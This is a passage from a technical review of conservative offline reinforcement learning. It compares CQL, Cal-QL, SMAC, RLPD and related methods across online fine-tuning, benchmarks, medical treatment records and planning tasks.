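Tuning probably also accounts for some of the gains. Kim and Oh searched 56 combinations, seven values of α by eight of $\lambda$, and took CQL's scores from earlier papers. If they chose the combination by simulator score and all 56 were equally good, the best score would still be about 2.3 standard deviations of the noise above the average. Their Walker2d comparison, which varies α for both methods, is therefore better evidence than the totals.

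It is also unclear whether a milder penalty is always better. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of the pessimism matters more than its amount in new environments. Their example is a two-jointed robot arm that must reach the centre of a circle. The training data covers four shoulder positions, a quarter turn apart, and the test covers every rotation in between. They trained networks to reproduce Q-values they had deliberately lowered.

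They prove that if the lowered values are the same in all four positions, and the best action's value stays far enough above the others, a very wide network will with high probability also act optimally at the new rotations, however low the lowered values are. Lowered values that differ between positions can guarantee failure, even when they are milder. In experiments with 50 seeds, performance with matching values stayed near the optimum even when the values were too low by ten times the largest return. Values that differed between positions never did better than matching ones, and did worse the further they were lowered.

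A large α can still do harm in CQL. Weltevrede and colleagues supply values that already rank the actions correctly in training, whereas CQL lowers each action's value according to how often the action appears in the data. If the data covers one shoulder position better than another, a larger α increases the mismatch between the two positions. For tasks with a known symmetry, Weltevrede and colleagues recommend training the actor to choose matching actions in rotated copies of each state. With CQL, this improved generalisation more than adding the rotated copies to the dataset did.

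## Continuing online after conservative training

Q-values can be far too low without harm if they rank the actions correctly. An agent that starts collecting its own data can lose that ranking, because the new data corrects some values before others. As a result, performance often drops sharply when online learning starts after conservative training, and it does not always recover.

### How a poor action overtakes a good one

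Suppose a good action is worth 50 and a poor one 10, but the critic rates them 5 and −35. Both ratings are 45 too low, so the agent still prefers the good action. Online, it tries the poor action at random and gets a return much better than −35, so the critic raises that action's rating towards 10. The good action is still rated 5, so the agent switches to the poor one once its rating passes 5. The agent's return falls from 50 to 10 even though the critic has become more accurate.

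Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, observed this pattern with CQL on an image-based pick-and-place task. The average Q-value was far below the true returns after offline training and jumped when online training began. Performance recovered as the values reached a realistic range. Kim and Oh add that when training switches from CQL to soft actor-critic, a larger offline α worsens the performance drop, as this explanation predicts.

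Values can also fall. If the good action leads to an unfamiliar state where the critic rates the actor's choice −35, and the reward is 0, the new target for the good action is about −35. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, call this a "downward spiral" and observe it when the agent discards its offline data. On one kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell almost to zero and never recovered. The critic's error stayed small on the new data but grew on the old data, and it grew more when they kept less of the old data.

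A conservative penalty cannot be the whole cause of the collapse, because performance also collapsed on the same task with IQL, an offline method that never uses the values of unrecorded actions in its targets. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) also found that IQL got worse online in most MuJoCo environments, although on Hopper it eventually surpassed its starting level. In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) penalised the critic for moving away from its offline values. The critic changed more slowly, but performance still collapsed.

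### Calibrated Q-learning

Cal-QL, the method Nakamoto and colleagues propose, stops the penalty from lowering Q-values once they reach the value of a reference policy. Its regulariser is

$$\alpha \Big( \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D},\, a \sim \pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\, V^{\text{ref}}(s)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)] \Big).$$

The penalty uses the larger of $Q(s,a)$ and $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$. If $Q(s,a)$ is larger, the penalty works as in CQL. If $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ is larger, the penalty no longer pushes $Q(s,a)$ down, because $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ doesn't depend on $Q$. The critic is calibrated if its average value under the policy is at least $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ in every state in the dataset.

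The reference is normally the behaviour policy, because the dataset already contains its returns. $V^{\text{ref}}(s)$ can be the discounted reward that followed $s$ in the recorded trajectory. If the behaviour policy earns 30 in the example above, a calibrated critic's estimate for the good action is at least 30, so the poor action no longer looks better at 10. An action truly worth 35 could still look better than the good action, so the floor limits how much performance can drop but doesn't rule out a drop.

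The second term raises values, while the floor itself does not. In a table, if the values of all the policy's actions are below the floor, only $-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}[Q]$ remains, and it sets each recorded action's value to its target plus α. The regulariser is then optimistic about recorded actions until the values rise back to the floor.

For an idealised version with $K$ online episodes of $H$ steps, Nakamoto and colleagues bound the regret, up to constants and logarithms, by the smaller of

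$$C_{\text{ref}}\, H\sqrt{dK \log N} \quad \text{and} \quad K\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_1) - V^{\text{ref}}(s_1)\big] + H\sqrt{d_{\text{ref}} K \log N}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of candidate Q-functions, $d$ measures their complexity, and $C$ measures how poorly the data covers the best policy. The subscript means that a quantity is computed over calibrated functions only, which cannot make it larger. The proof splits the regret as the MEX proof does, and the floor limits how far the estimated value can fall below the optimum.

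The second expression helps only if the reference is nearly optimal or the online run is short. If the reference falls short of optimal by 0.1 per episode, the expression's first term reaches 1,000 after 10,000 episodes.

### What Cal-QL gained

The experiments compared Cal-QL with CQL continued online and with CQL followed by soft actor-critic without a penalty. All three kept using the offline data. These are average scores before and after online training:

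| Tasks | CQL | CQL, then no penalty | Cal-QL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, four mazes | 46.5 → 89.8 | 47.0 → 49.0 | 47.0 → 95.0 |
| Kitchen, three datasets | 46.7 → 53.0 | 50.3 → 2.3 | 42.3 → 75.7 |
| Robot hand, three tasks | 27.7 → 56.7 | 26.0 → 25.3 | 39.0 → 96.3 |
| Pick-and-place from images | 50 → 97 | 42 → 41 | 49 → 99 |
| Locomotion, 15 datasets | 66 → 96 | – | 60 → 90 |

Online training raised the average score over the first 11 tasks from 44 to 90 for Cal-QL and from 42 to 71 for CQL. With the penalty removed entirely, the score fell from 42 to 29. The ant-maze average without the penalty combines very different results, as the agent reached 98 in both medium mazes and 0 in both large ones.

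The floor did not help on the locomotion tasks. A further experiment suggests why its benefit depends on the data's coverage. With a narrow maze dataset from one scripted controller, CQL's values were much too low and its performance dropped and did not recover, while Cal-QL improved steadily. With a diverse dataset, the values were almost never below the floor, and the two methods performed similarly.

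The pick-and-place result also bears on the choice of α, which Nakamoto and colleagues set to 5 offline and 0.5 online for both CQL and Cal-QL on that task. Even without the floor, the score reached 97 with the penalty at a tenth of its offline strength, but removing the penalty left it at 41.

Anyone copying the Python listing in their appendix should check the sampling code. The listing applies the floor to the policy's actions but not to uniformly random ones. It also subtracts the uniform density when it should subtract the logarithm of that density to compute the importance weight. With six action dimensions, each ranging from −1 to 1, this makes the weight of every uniform sample 65 times too small.

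### A uniform random policy as the reference

Nakamoto and colleagues do not test a uniform random policy as the reference, so its effect here is inferred. The floor would be the return of an agent that acts at random. If that return is 2 in the earlier example, the good action's rating of 5 is already above the floor, so the floor does not raise it and the poor action still overtakes the good action. Such a floor protects only against actions worse than acting at random.

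In a maze where random behaviour almost never reaches the goal, the floor is close to 0. It would stop the penalty from driving values down to −1,000,000, as happened in some CQL runs, but would not bring them near the returns of a good policy. With a reference this poor, the second expression in the regret bound is useless, and the guarantee is roughly what an uncalibrated method would have.

The floor would also be harder to estimate. A dataset contains the returns of the policy that collected it, not those of a random one. Learning them offline means averaging the next state's Q-values over all actions, including unrecorded ones, so extrapolation errors remain. (Unlike a baseline subtracted inside the loss, a floor does not depend on the current Q-values, so an error in it does not cancel.)

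The three random locomotion datasets come closest to testing a uniform reference, because a randomly initialised network supplied both the data and the reference. After online training, Cal-QL averaged 77 on these datasets and CQL averaged 98. A uniform reference is therefore worth using only to guard against runaway values.

### Matching slopes instead of levels

In *SMAC*, De Lara and Shkurti explain the drop differently, in terms of the network's parameters. They took an agent's parameters before and after online training and tested networks along the straight line between them. For agents whose performance had dropped online, the networks in between also performed badly, while for the others performance generally rose all along the line. On this view, offline training finds a good policy, but gradient descent has to cross a region of bad ones to reach a better policy.

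At soft actor-critic's optimum, the policy is a softmax of the Q-values, so an action's log-probability and its Q-value slope in the same direction as the action changes. Their remedy builds on this. SMAC trains the critic offline to have slopes like those of the data:

$$\kappa\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\| \nabla_a Q(s,a) - c(s)\, \nabla_a \ln \hat\beta(a|s) \big\|^2\Big].$$

A diffusion model, with predictions steered towards high-return behaviour, supplies the gradient of $\ln\hat\beta$, and a small network learns the scale $c(s)$. Half the actions come from the policy and half are uniformly random. Adding a constant to every Q-value leaves the term unchanged, so the term can favour recorded actions without lowering all the Q-values together.

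The experiments cover six D4RL tasks with five seeds each. Every agent started with 5,000 steps from its offline policy, then trained for 200,000 steps on half offline and half online data. With soft actor-critic as the online algorithm, the average shortfall from the best return seen on each task was:

| Task | CQL or Cal-QL | SMAC |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-replay | 293.7 | 386.3 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 1,553.7 | 650.5 |
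| Kitchen, partial | 467.1 | 131.4 |
| Robot hand, door | 134.5 | 50.3 |
| Robot hand, pen | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Robot hand, relocate | 98.1 | 62.8 |

The conservative method is CQL on the first two tasks and Cal-QL on the others. SMAC showed no initial drop on any task, while Cal-QL dropped on three of four. SMAC's shortfall was 34 to 58 per cent lower than that of the best other offline and online combination on four tasks, and higher on Hopper and Walker2d.

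Part of the gap comes from pairing Cal-QL with an unsuitable online algorithm. On the kitchen task, Cal-QL's shortfall fell from 467.1 to 256.6 when training continued with TD3 plus an imitation term. Continuing with Cal-QL itself also avoided the collapse, but improvement was slow. The comparison may also be flawed, because the appendix gives Cal-QL's floor with a minimum instead of a maximum, which would penalise the values that are already too low. This may be only a misprint.

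The geometric account is plausible but not yet an alternative to the one about values. The line can only be drawn after online training, so it can't be used to predict a drop, and a critic with badly scaled values could produce the same pattern. More data does not seem to prevent the drop, since the other methods still dropped on the door task after training on over 10 million samples. SMAC also depends on the Muon optimiser. With the more common Adam, its performance dropped on three of the six tasks. Its offline training takes about twice as long as Cal-QL's.

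### Fifty demonstrations and a real robot

Conservative training can also work on a physical robot with little data. In *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Image-Based Grasping with Scarce Demonstrations*, Chan, Leung and Bergstra (2024) trained an arm with a suction gripper to lift a bag of rice out of a bin, using camera images and 50 human demonstrations. Their method builds on CQL, keeps a penalty weight of 1, and does not use Cal-QL's floor.

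They replace the target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that normally supplies the targets, with a term that makes the critic's internal features for different states and actions less alike. Updating the value of one action then changes the values of others less.

After offline training, the robot succeeded on 24 per cent of attempts, compared with 34 per cent for plain imitation. Its success rate rose to nearly 70 per cent within 200 online attempts. An agent that also trained its image network exceeded 90 per cent after 800 attempts. Those 800 attempts take 80 minutes at six seconds each, and the learning updates between them add about nine hours.

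Two versions of CQL without the feature term never grasped the bag, before or after online training. Their Q-values exceeded the highest possible return, so the cause was the usual overestimation rather than excessive pessimism. Chan and colleagues did not try removing the penalty online, so the study shows that improvement can be fast with a penalty, but not that the penalty was needed.

Penalising the policy's own actions left the critic with several misleading peaks, and penalising uniformly random actions worked much better. The penalty on each random action $a'$ is weighted by $1 - e^{-\|a - a'\|^2}$, where $a$ is the action recorded in the demonstration, so random actions close to $a$ are barely penalised.

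### Training without a penalty

An agent that can collect data may not need conservatism at all. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, skip offline training and run soft actor-critic from scratch. Their method, RLPD, fills half of each batch with offline data and half with new data, uses ten critics, and makes many updates per step. It also normalises the critic's internal features, which ensures that

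$$|Q(s,a)| \le \|w\|$$

for every action, where $w$ contains the last layer's weights. The weights can still grow, so this is no fixed ceiling, but an unseen action can no longer get a value far beyond those of recorded ones. Acting online corrects the smaller overestimates.

On 21 tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, including offline training followed by online training. It often caught up with them within about 10,000 online steps, and on the door task it did 2.5 times as well. With only 22 expert demonstrations for the robot-hand tasks, it beat earlier work, but without the normalisation it made no progress. However, RLPD behaves nearly randomly at first, which is acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a robot.

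Zhou and colleagues found Cal-QL slower than RLPD on three tasks, even though Cal-QL started from a trained agent. Their method, WSRL, keeps the trained agent but drops the penalty and the offline data. It first collects 5,000 steps with the policy frozen, then trains with soft actor-critic, ten normalised critics and four updates per step.

In the earlier example, the frozen policy supplies data on the good action, so that action's estimated value can rise before the agent learns much about the poor one. The correction takes time, though. If the good action earns 0.5 at every step and the target network moves 0.5 per cent of the way to the critic at each update, the estimate needs about 2,400 updates to rise from 5 to 10, and about 44,000 to rise from 5 to 45.

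### Where the comparisons disagree

WSRL outperformed earlier methods in its own paper, but Cho and colleagues found that no length of warm-up reliably prevented a collapse. In their controlled tests of CQL without offline data, removing the penalty online gave equal or better final performance on all four tasks. Discarding the offline data often caused the early collapse.

This seems to contradict the fall from 42 to 29 in the Cal-QL experiments, where agents did badly without the penalty even though they kept their offline data. But the agents Cho and colleagues tested had no offline data, with or without the penalty, so both versions could collapse early. Their result supports removing the penalty eventually, but it is little evidence that removing it at the start of online training is safe.

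Their method, ANCHOR, protects the policy instead of the values. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] - w_t\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{off}}(\cdot|s)\big), \qquad w_t = w_0 \max\Big(1 - \frac{t}{T}, 0\Big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the offline policy, and the critic keeps a small fixed penalty. In the example, the anchor stops the actor from switching to the poor action while the good one still has a low rating. Over six tasks and five seeds, ANCHOR had the best average final success rate and much smaller early drops.

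Two other studies also move away from the offline critic's values. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts a new critic online and finds it more accurate than one carried over from offline training, whose values stay too low. *OGPO* (2026) reports Q-values that fluctuate above and below the true returns, and has the actor maximise cautious estimates of how much better one action is than another.

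The largest comparison suggests that no single method will always work best. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) predict the better approach from whether the offline policy earns more than the dataset's average return. They tested 63 combinations of dataset and offline algorithm, with ten seeds each. When the policy was better, methods that preserve it won in 24 of 32 cases. When the data was better, methods that reuse the data won in 19 of 23. When the two were about equal, they predicted a tie, which occurred in only 2 of 8 cases. They count keeping the penalty during online training as a way of preserving the policy, because the penalty discourages actions missing from data that the policy itself began to collect.

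### When to keep, weaken or remove the penalty

1. **Measure the gap in values.** Run the frozen offline policy for about 5,000 steps, if that is safe, and compare its discounted returns with the critic's predictions. If the predictions are far too low, retrain with Cal-QL or update only the critic on old and new data until they are closer.
2. **Compare the policy with the data.** If the data has the higher average return, fill half of each batch with it. If early failures are cheap, RLPD is then the method to beat. If the policy is better, preserve it with an anchor, and keep the offline data as well if possible.
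3. **Choose the starting weight.** Keep the full penalty if any drop is unacceptable, and expect slow improvement. Otherwise, start at a tenth of the offline α. Start at zero only if failures are cheap or a trial run shows no drop, and use normalised critics.
4. **Lower the weight on a schedule.** Hold it for $T$ steps, then reduce it to zero over another $T$:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{10}\, \min\Big(1,\; \max\Big(0,\; 2 - \frac{t}{T}\Big)\Big).$$

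5. **Watch the return, not only the critic.** If the return stays clearly below its starting level, restore the last good agent and go back to the previous weight.

A $T$ of 100,000 steps is a reasonable first choice, since Cho and colleagues look for early collapse over that period. The schedule combines a tenfold cut that worked in one Cal-QL domain with the linear decline that ANCHOR applies to its anchor, but nobody has tested the two together. Automatically tuning α to meet a target gap would undo the schedule, so it has to be turned off.

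How long to protect the offline policy from changes depends on how good it is. Suppose the best policy would succeed in 90 per cent of episodes. If the offline policy succeeds in 70 per cent, keeping it fixed for 100 episodes yields about 20 fewer successes than the best policy would, whereas a collapse to zero over the same period would yield 90 fewer. If the offline policy succeeds in only 10 per cent, keeping it fixed yields about 80 fewer, which is almost as bad as a collapse, so there is little reason to delay changing it.

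## When conservative objectives help and when they fail

An agent that never trains online cannot recover from a badly chosen penalty. How much CQL helps such an agent depends mostly on whether the dataset contains the good actions, how many policies produced it, how many actions there are and how often each one appears. Researchers usually compare CQL with plain imitation, TD3+BC and implicit Q-learning (IQL), none of which lowers the Q-values of unseen actions.

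TD3+BC trains the critic as usual and restrains the actor, which maximises

$$\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - \|\pi(s) - a\|^2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded action. The factor $\lambda$ shrinks as the Q-values grow, so the balance does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

IQL trains a second network, $V(s)$, towards the high end of the Q-values of recorded actions, and uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the critic's target. The loss for $V$ weights squared errors by $\tau$ where $Q$ is above $V$ and by $1-\tau$ where it is below. With $\tau = 0.9$ and two equally common actions worth 1 and 0, $V$ settles at 0.9. If the better action makes up only a tenth of the data, $V$ settles at 0.5, so IQL also undervalues rare good actions, but never by more than the spread of the recorded values. Its actor imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to the better ones.

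### One source or several

The 2026 comparison by Kim and Oh covers 15 locomotion datasets. These are the average scores over the three robots:

| Dataset | Imitation | TD3+BC | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 2.4 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| medium | 56.1 | 63.8 | 64.0 | 57.8 |
| medium-replay | 24.8 | 62.4 | 70.9 | 72.0 |
| medium-expert | 62.7 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 |
| expert | 102.1 | 104.9 | 104.8 | 100.4 |

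Over all 15 datasets, CQL averages 67.3, TD3+BC 67.5 and IQL 68.9. The table mixes reproduced scores with scores from earlier papers, so differences of a few points mean little.

CQL beats imitation by 47 points on medium-replay data and by 34 on medium-expert data, where several policies took different actions in similar states and the rewards show which actions were better. On medium and expert data, which each come from a single policy, CQL is within 2 points of imitation.

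Expert data leaves little room for improvement. The medium datasets leave more, but CQL misses most of it. On Hopper medium, imitation scores 54.1 and CQL 53.0, while CPQL, the multi-step variant that works with a smaller α, scores 99.7. Some of that gap probably comes from CPQL's larger tuning budget, but 47 points is hard to explain by tuning alone. CQL's penalty seems too strong for this narrow data, keeping the policy closer to the recorded actions than safety requires.

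Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. For ordinary CQL without sampling error, the bound is proportional to α and grows as the learned policy moves away from the data. This leaves room for a large α to do harm, but does not prove that it does.

### Data from random policies

A value penalty has less to correct when the data come from a random policy, because few actions are missing from them. In the original CQL experiments, soft actor-critic with no penalty averaged 15.3 on the three random datasets, and CQL averaged 17.7, with four seeds. On the medium datasets, soft actor-critic averaged less than 1 and CQL averaged 60.5.

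The penalty can also be large on such data, because any policy that strongly favours one action diverges from a near-uniform dataset. Suppose the dataset contains ten equally common actions. A policy that always takes one of them has a chi-squared divergence of $1/0.1 - 1 = 9$, so CQL in effect subtracts 9α from its reward at every step. The penalty depends on the action's share of the dataset, not on the number of examples, so it is the same even if the dataset holds thousands of examples of that action.

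This may be why milder penalties help so much on the random datasets, where CPQL averages 30.5, three times CQL's score. The settings also matter. CQL scores 17.5 on HalfCheetah random in Kim and Oh's table, but it scored 35.4 in the original 2020 experiments, where soft actor-critic scored 30.5. The 17.9-point difference between the two CQL results is larger than the 4.9-point gain that the original experiments attributed to the penalty.

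### Recordings of a whole training run

Kang and colleagues found a clearer failure when they tested eight algorithms in one framework on two benchmarks. D4RL's locomotion data mostly come from one or two fixed policies. RL Unplugged samples the replay buffer of an online agent over its entire training, so its returns range almost evenly from poor to good. The totals below are normalised scores for D4RL and raw returns for RL Unplugged:

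| Method | D4RL locomotion, nine datasets | RL Unplugged, six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 469.6 | 1,730.4 |
| Soft actor-critic, no penalty | 91.1 | 3,089.7 |
| TD3+BC | 597.7 | 2,425.7 |
| IQL | 690.2 | 3,076.9 |
| CRR | 703.9 | 3,000.3 |
| CQL | 717.9 | 2,076.6 |

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leads on D4RL but scores a third lower than soft actor-critic on RL Unplugged. Three tasks account for the deficit: swinging up a pole on a cart (318 for CQL against 817 for soft actor-critic), turning an object with a finger (135 against 529) and keeping a walker upright (273 against 568). CQL did better than soft actor-critic at walking and running.

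Kang and colleagues suspect that the lower bound is too loose for CQL to exploit rare but good data. The tabular solution supports this suspicion. If the policy settles on an action that makes up 5 per cent of the data, the two-term penalty lowers that action's value by 19α and raises every other action's by α. Before the penalty, the action's value must therefore exceed every other action's by more than 20α for it to remain the highest. In a recording of a whole training run, the best behaviour appears late and may well be that rare.

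Reward scale may also explain the failure. RL Unplugged's control tasks give a reward of at most 1 per step, whereas an expert on D4RL's Hopper task receives about 3.2. An α that suits D4RL is then about three times too strong for RL Unplugged. Kang and colleagues used one fixed configuration per algorithm, so a separate search over α on RL Unplugged would show how much of the failure is due to scale.

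Mixed data alone was not enough for the unpenalised method, soft actor-critic, to do well. D4RL's medium-replay sets also record training, but only until the policy reaches the medium level, and in the later release used here they hold at most about 400,000 transitions. On these sets, soft actor-critic scored a total of 43.5 over the three robots, while CQL scored 224.8. Removing the penalty seems safe only when the data is broad enough to include the outcomes of both good and bad actions.

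### What has become of the 2020 results

CQL's record looked much stronger in 2020, when Kumar and colleagues reported an average score of 98.0 on mixtures of random and expert data, compared with 19.8 for soft actor-critic and 12.2 for BEAR. In their comparison, CQL was the only method to make real progress in the larger ant mazes and the only one to beat imitation learning on human demonstrations with the robot hand.

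Several of these results look weaker now, partly because imitation itself does better when someone tunes it. These are total scores from the original paper and from the later runs by Kang and colleagues:

| Tasks | Imitation, 2020 | CQL, 2020 | Imitation, 2023 | CQL, 2023 | IQL, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, three datasets | 115.1 | 144.6 | 150.4 | 128.5 | 153.4 |
| Robot hand, pen, two datasets | 91.3 | 76.7 | 113.1 | 100.3 | 111.9 |
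| Ant, six mazes | 120.0 | 303.6 | 98.5 | 89.0 | 384.0 |

The most serious discrepancy is in the ant mazes. Kang and colleagues followed the official configuration and searched the settings carefully, but CQL scored close to 0 in all four larger mazes. The original result is within reach, since Nakamoto and colleagues' CQL agents averaged 46.5 in four ant mazes before online training, but it evidently depends on details that the official settings do not specify. Kim and Oh's 2026 table repeats the six original maze scores to the decimal, so it adds no new evidence about CQL in the ant mazes.

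In the original locomotion table, all five comparison methods have exactly the same Walker2d scores on the medium-expert data as on the mixed data, which suggests a copying error. CQL's apparent lead of 98.7 to 11.3 on the medium-expert data is therefore unreliable.

Tuning and scoring rules explain much of the rest. CQL leads IQL by 28 points on D4RL locomotion after a search over implementation choices on those same tasks. Before the search, it led by 6 points, with 698.5 to IQL's 692.4. TD3+BC totals 597.7 when scored by a running average at the end of training, and 737.8 when scored by its best result during training. This 140-point difference moves TD3+BC from well below CQL to above it, and picking the best result requires a simulator. In Kim and Oh's table, TD3+BC and CQL are nearly level on the same nine datasets, at 677.4 and 678.4.

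Neither study ran ReBRAC, a 2023 extension of TD3+BC that penalises distance from the data in both the actor and the critic's targets, and adds larger networks and layer normalisation. ReBRAC's two penalties were tuned for each dataset, so its published scores are not comparable with those of a CQL agent that uses one α throughout. Running new comparisons with an equal number of trial runs for each method would be more informative than collecting more published scores.

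Evidence on ensembles is also incomplete. Kumar and colleagues found that the minimum over 20 Q-networks still overestimated values badly. In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) later made the idea work with far larger ensembles, of up to 500 networks on Hopper, and then reduced the number by training the networks to differ from one another. Kang and colleagues left such methods out because they require so much compute. An ensemble may therefore be the better choice when compute is plentiful, but these studies do not compare ensembles with CQL using equal compute.

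Newer benchmarks have not filled the gap. OGBench, a 2024 collection of goal-reaching tasks, came with reference results for six methods, including a version of IQL but not CQL.

### Small datasets and large action sets

A theorem in the CQL paper relates the risk of using CQL to the amount of data and the number of actions. Let $\hat J$ be the return estimated from the dataset, $n(s)$ the number of visits to a state and $D(s)$ the chi-squared divergence. With high probability, the learned policy satisfies

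$$J(\pi) \ge J(\beta) + \big(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\beta)\big) - c\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{|\mathcal{A}|\,(D(s)+1)}{n(s)}}\Big],$$

where $c$ depends on the discount and on how noisy the environment is. The middle term is the improvement that the dataset promises, which is at least $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[D]/(1-\gamma)$. The last term is the possible loss from sampling error. A tenfold cut in data multiplies it by 3.2, and going from 13 actions to 25 multiplies it by 1.4. Staying close to the data keeps $D$ small, so the penalty is worth most when visits are few.

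The Atari results show the same pattern. With 1 per cent of an online agent's data, CQL beat two unpenalised methods on all five games, scoring 14,012 against 384 on Q*bert and 61 against 11 on Breakout. With 10 per cent of the data, it won only three games, and its lead on Q*bert shrank to 13,856 against 8,624. On Asterix, CQL scored 592 with the smaller dataset and 156 with the larger one. The α used with the larger dataset was a quarter as large, so these runs do not isolate the effect of more data.

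It is harder to judge whether conservative objectives help when actions are continuous and have many dimensions. In Kim and Oh's table, CQL's scores on eight datasets for the robot hand, which has 24 action dimensions, total 93.6, compared with 93.9 for imitation and 118.1 for IQL. Noise in the sampled penalty could partly explain CQL's low total. But these datasets also contain few demonstrations, and most of the scores are close to 0 for every method.

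### When doctors rarely choose the better treatment

Medical records combine a large dataset with treatment choices that are very unevenly distributed. In *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023), Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues trained CQL on 1.3 million outpatient visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the agent could keep the prescription, raise or lower the dose, or start one of ten kinds of drug. It earned 1 point if the patient's long-term blood sugar was on target at the next visit, and lost 2 for an episode of low blood sugar and 4 for complications or death.

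The most common of the 13 options made up 64 per cent of the data, and the rarest 0.01 per cent. Doctors left the treatment unchanged at 51 per cent of the visits where blood sugar was above target. Some of these decisions may reflect short consultations rather than medical judgement, and a method that favours common actions will copy them.

| Agent | Agrees with the doctor | Steps up treatment when blood sugar is too high | Estimated value |
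|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 ± 3.5 |
| Double DQN, no penalty | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 ± 1.6 |
| CQL, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 ± 1.0 |
| CQL, α = 0.5 | 64.3% | 39.9% | 3.6 ± 0.8 |
| CQL, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 ± 1.0 |
| CQL on evened-out data | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 ± 0.4 |

The figures are averages over three seeds. Without a penalty, the agent almost always changes the treatment, which is medically implausible. With α at 0.5 or more, CQL steps up treatment no more often than the doctors do.

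The tabular formula shows why no single α suits such data. If the penalised policy is uniform over the 13 options, the penalty lowers the value of the rarest option by 768α. At α = 0.1 the reduction is 77, although no visit can earn more than 1. Bringing it below 1 would require an α of about 0.001, which would lower the value of an option with a 5 per cent share by less than 0.001. The log-sum-exp penalty weakens as a value falls, so the real reductions are smaller, but the imbalance between rare and common options remains.

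Nambiar and colleagues therefore changed the data instead. They copied visits with rare options and discarded visits with common ones until all 13 were equally frequent. If $w_a$ is the factor for option $a$, its share in a state becomes

$$\frac{w_a\, \beta(a|s)}{\sum_b w_b\, \beta(b|s)}.$$

The paper leaves out the denominator, but its argument still holds when the denominator is included. The rarest option had a factor of 776 and the most common one 0.12. Both end up with about 1/13 of the data, and the penalty no longer distinguishes between them.

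The paper's conclusion that resampling works better than tuning α is too strong. The difference between the estimated values, 5.7 for resampling and 5.5 for CQL with α = 0.1, is well within the variation between seeds, and 0.1 was the smallest α tested, so a smaller one might have done better. The ranking also changed when the agents had to obey four safety rules. The agent trained on evened-out data fell to 4.7, CQL with α = 0.1 stayed at 5.5, and a version that only thinned out the common options reached 5.8. Resampling has a clear advantage only in how often the agent steps up treatment, and Double DQN's rate of 97.5 per cent shows that stepping up more often is not always better.

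The estimated values are unreliable. They come from importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors made the choices the agent would have made. The agent agrees with the doctors at 41 per cent of visits, and patients have 18 visits on average. If visits were independent, the agent would match all 18 for about one patient in 8 million, so a few atypical patients can dominate the estimate. Even the doctors' own score varies by 3.5 between seeds, although an average over some 14,000 test patients should be stable.

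Copying also hides the sampling error that a conservative method is supposed to allow for. About 80 training visits with the rarest option became about 60,000, but they still carry only the information of 80. The agent trained on the resampled data followed a guideline against one class of drug for patients over 70 in 93.1 per cent of cases, compared with 98.7 per cent for CQL at α = 1.

The same researchers tried the method on 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis, with 25 combinations of doses. The most common combination made up 27 per cent of the data and the least common 2 per cent. With this milder imbalance, the estimated value was 0.175 at α = 1, 0.203 at α = 0.1 and 0.210 with evened-out data, and these differences were within the noise.

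Resampling promotes every rare action, good or bad. Luo and colleagues' selective penalty addresses the imbalance more directly by tying the policy only to recorded actions with high returns or better-than-average value, but they tested it on simulated robots.

### Learning from a planner's choices

Conservative terms can also help outside control benchmarks, for a reason other than overestimation. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained graph neural networks on planning problems such as stacking blocks or delivering parcels. An optimal planner, the teacher, solved small problems, and the networks had to generalise to larger ones. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the lowest cost of any plan that starts with $a$, so the agent takes the action with the lowest value, and a conservative term must raise the values of other actions.

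The training data contain only the teacher's action in each state. A network trained on them without a regulariser predicted the cost of the teacher's actions to within 0.54 on average, but its values for the other actions differed from its values for the teacher's actions by only 0.71. It had learned how far away the goal was, but its predictions barely depended on the action, so the agent often chose at random.

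Their remedy adds a penalty for every action $b$ that the teacher did not choose:

$$\sum_{b \ne a^*} \max\big(0,\; h^*(s) + 1 - Q(s,b)\big),$$

where $a^*$ is the teacher's action and $h^*(s)$ the optimal cost from state $s$. The penalty stops once the other action looks at least 1 more expensive, whereas CQL's keeps pushing. It treats equally good alternatives as worse, but the agent needs only one optimal action in each state. With this term, the average difference rose from 0.71 to 4.69.

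The main test adds up the share of problems solved at increasing sizes. Averaged over ten domains, this score rose from 13.5 without the regulariser to 69.3 with it. A network that estimates the value of states instead of actions, the standard approach, scored 39.1 and took about five times as long to run. On competition problems from seven domains, with a one-minute limit, the regularised network solved 57.9 per cent and LAMA-first, a strong conventional planner, solved 54.9 per cent. The planner was clearly better in the two domains involving planetary rovers and satellites.

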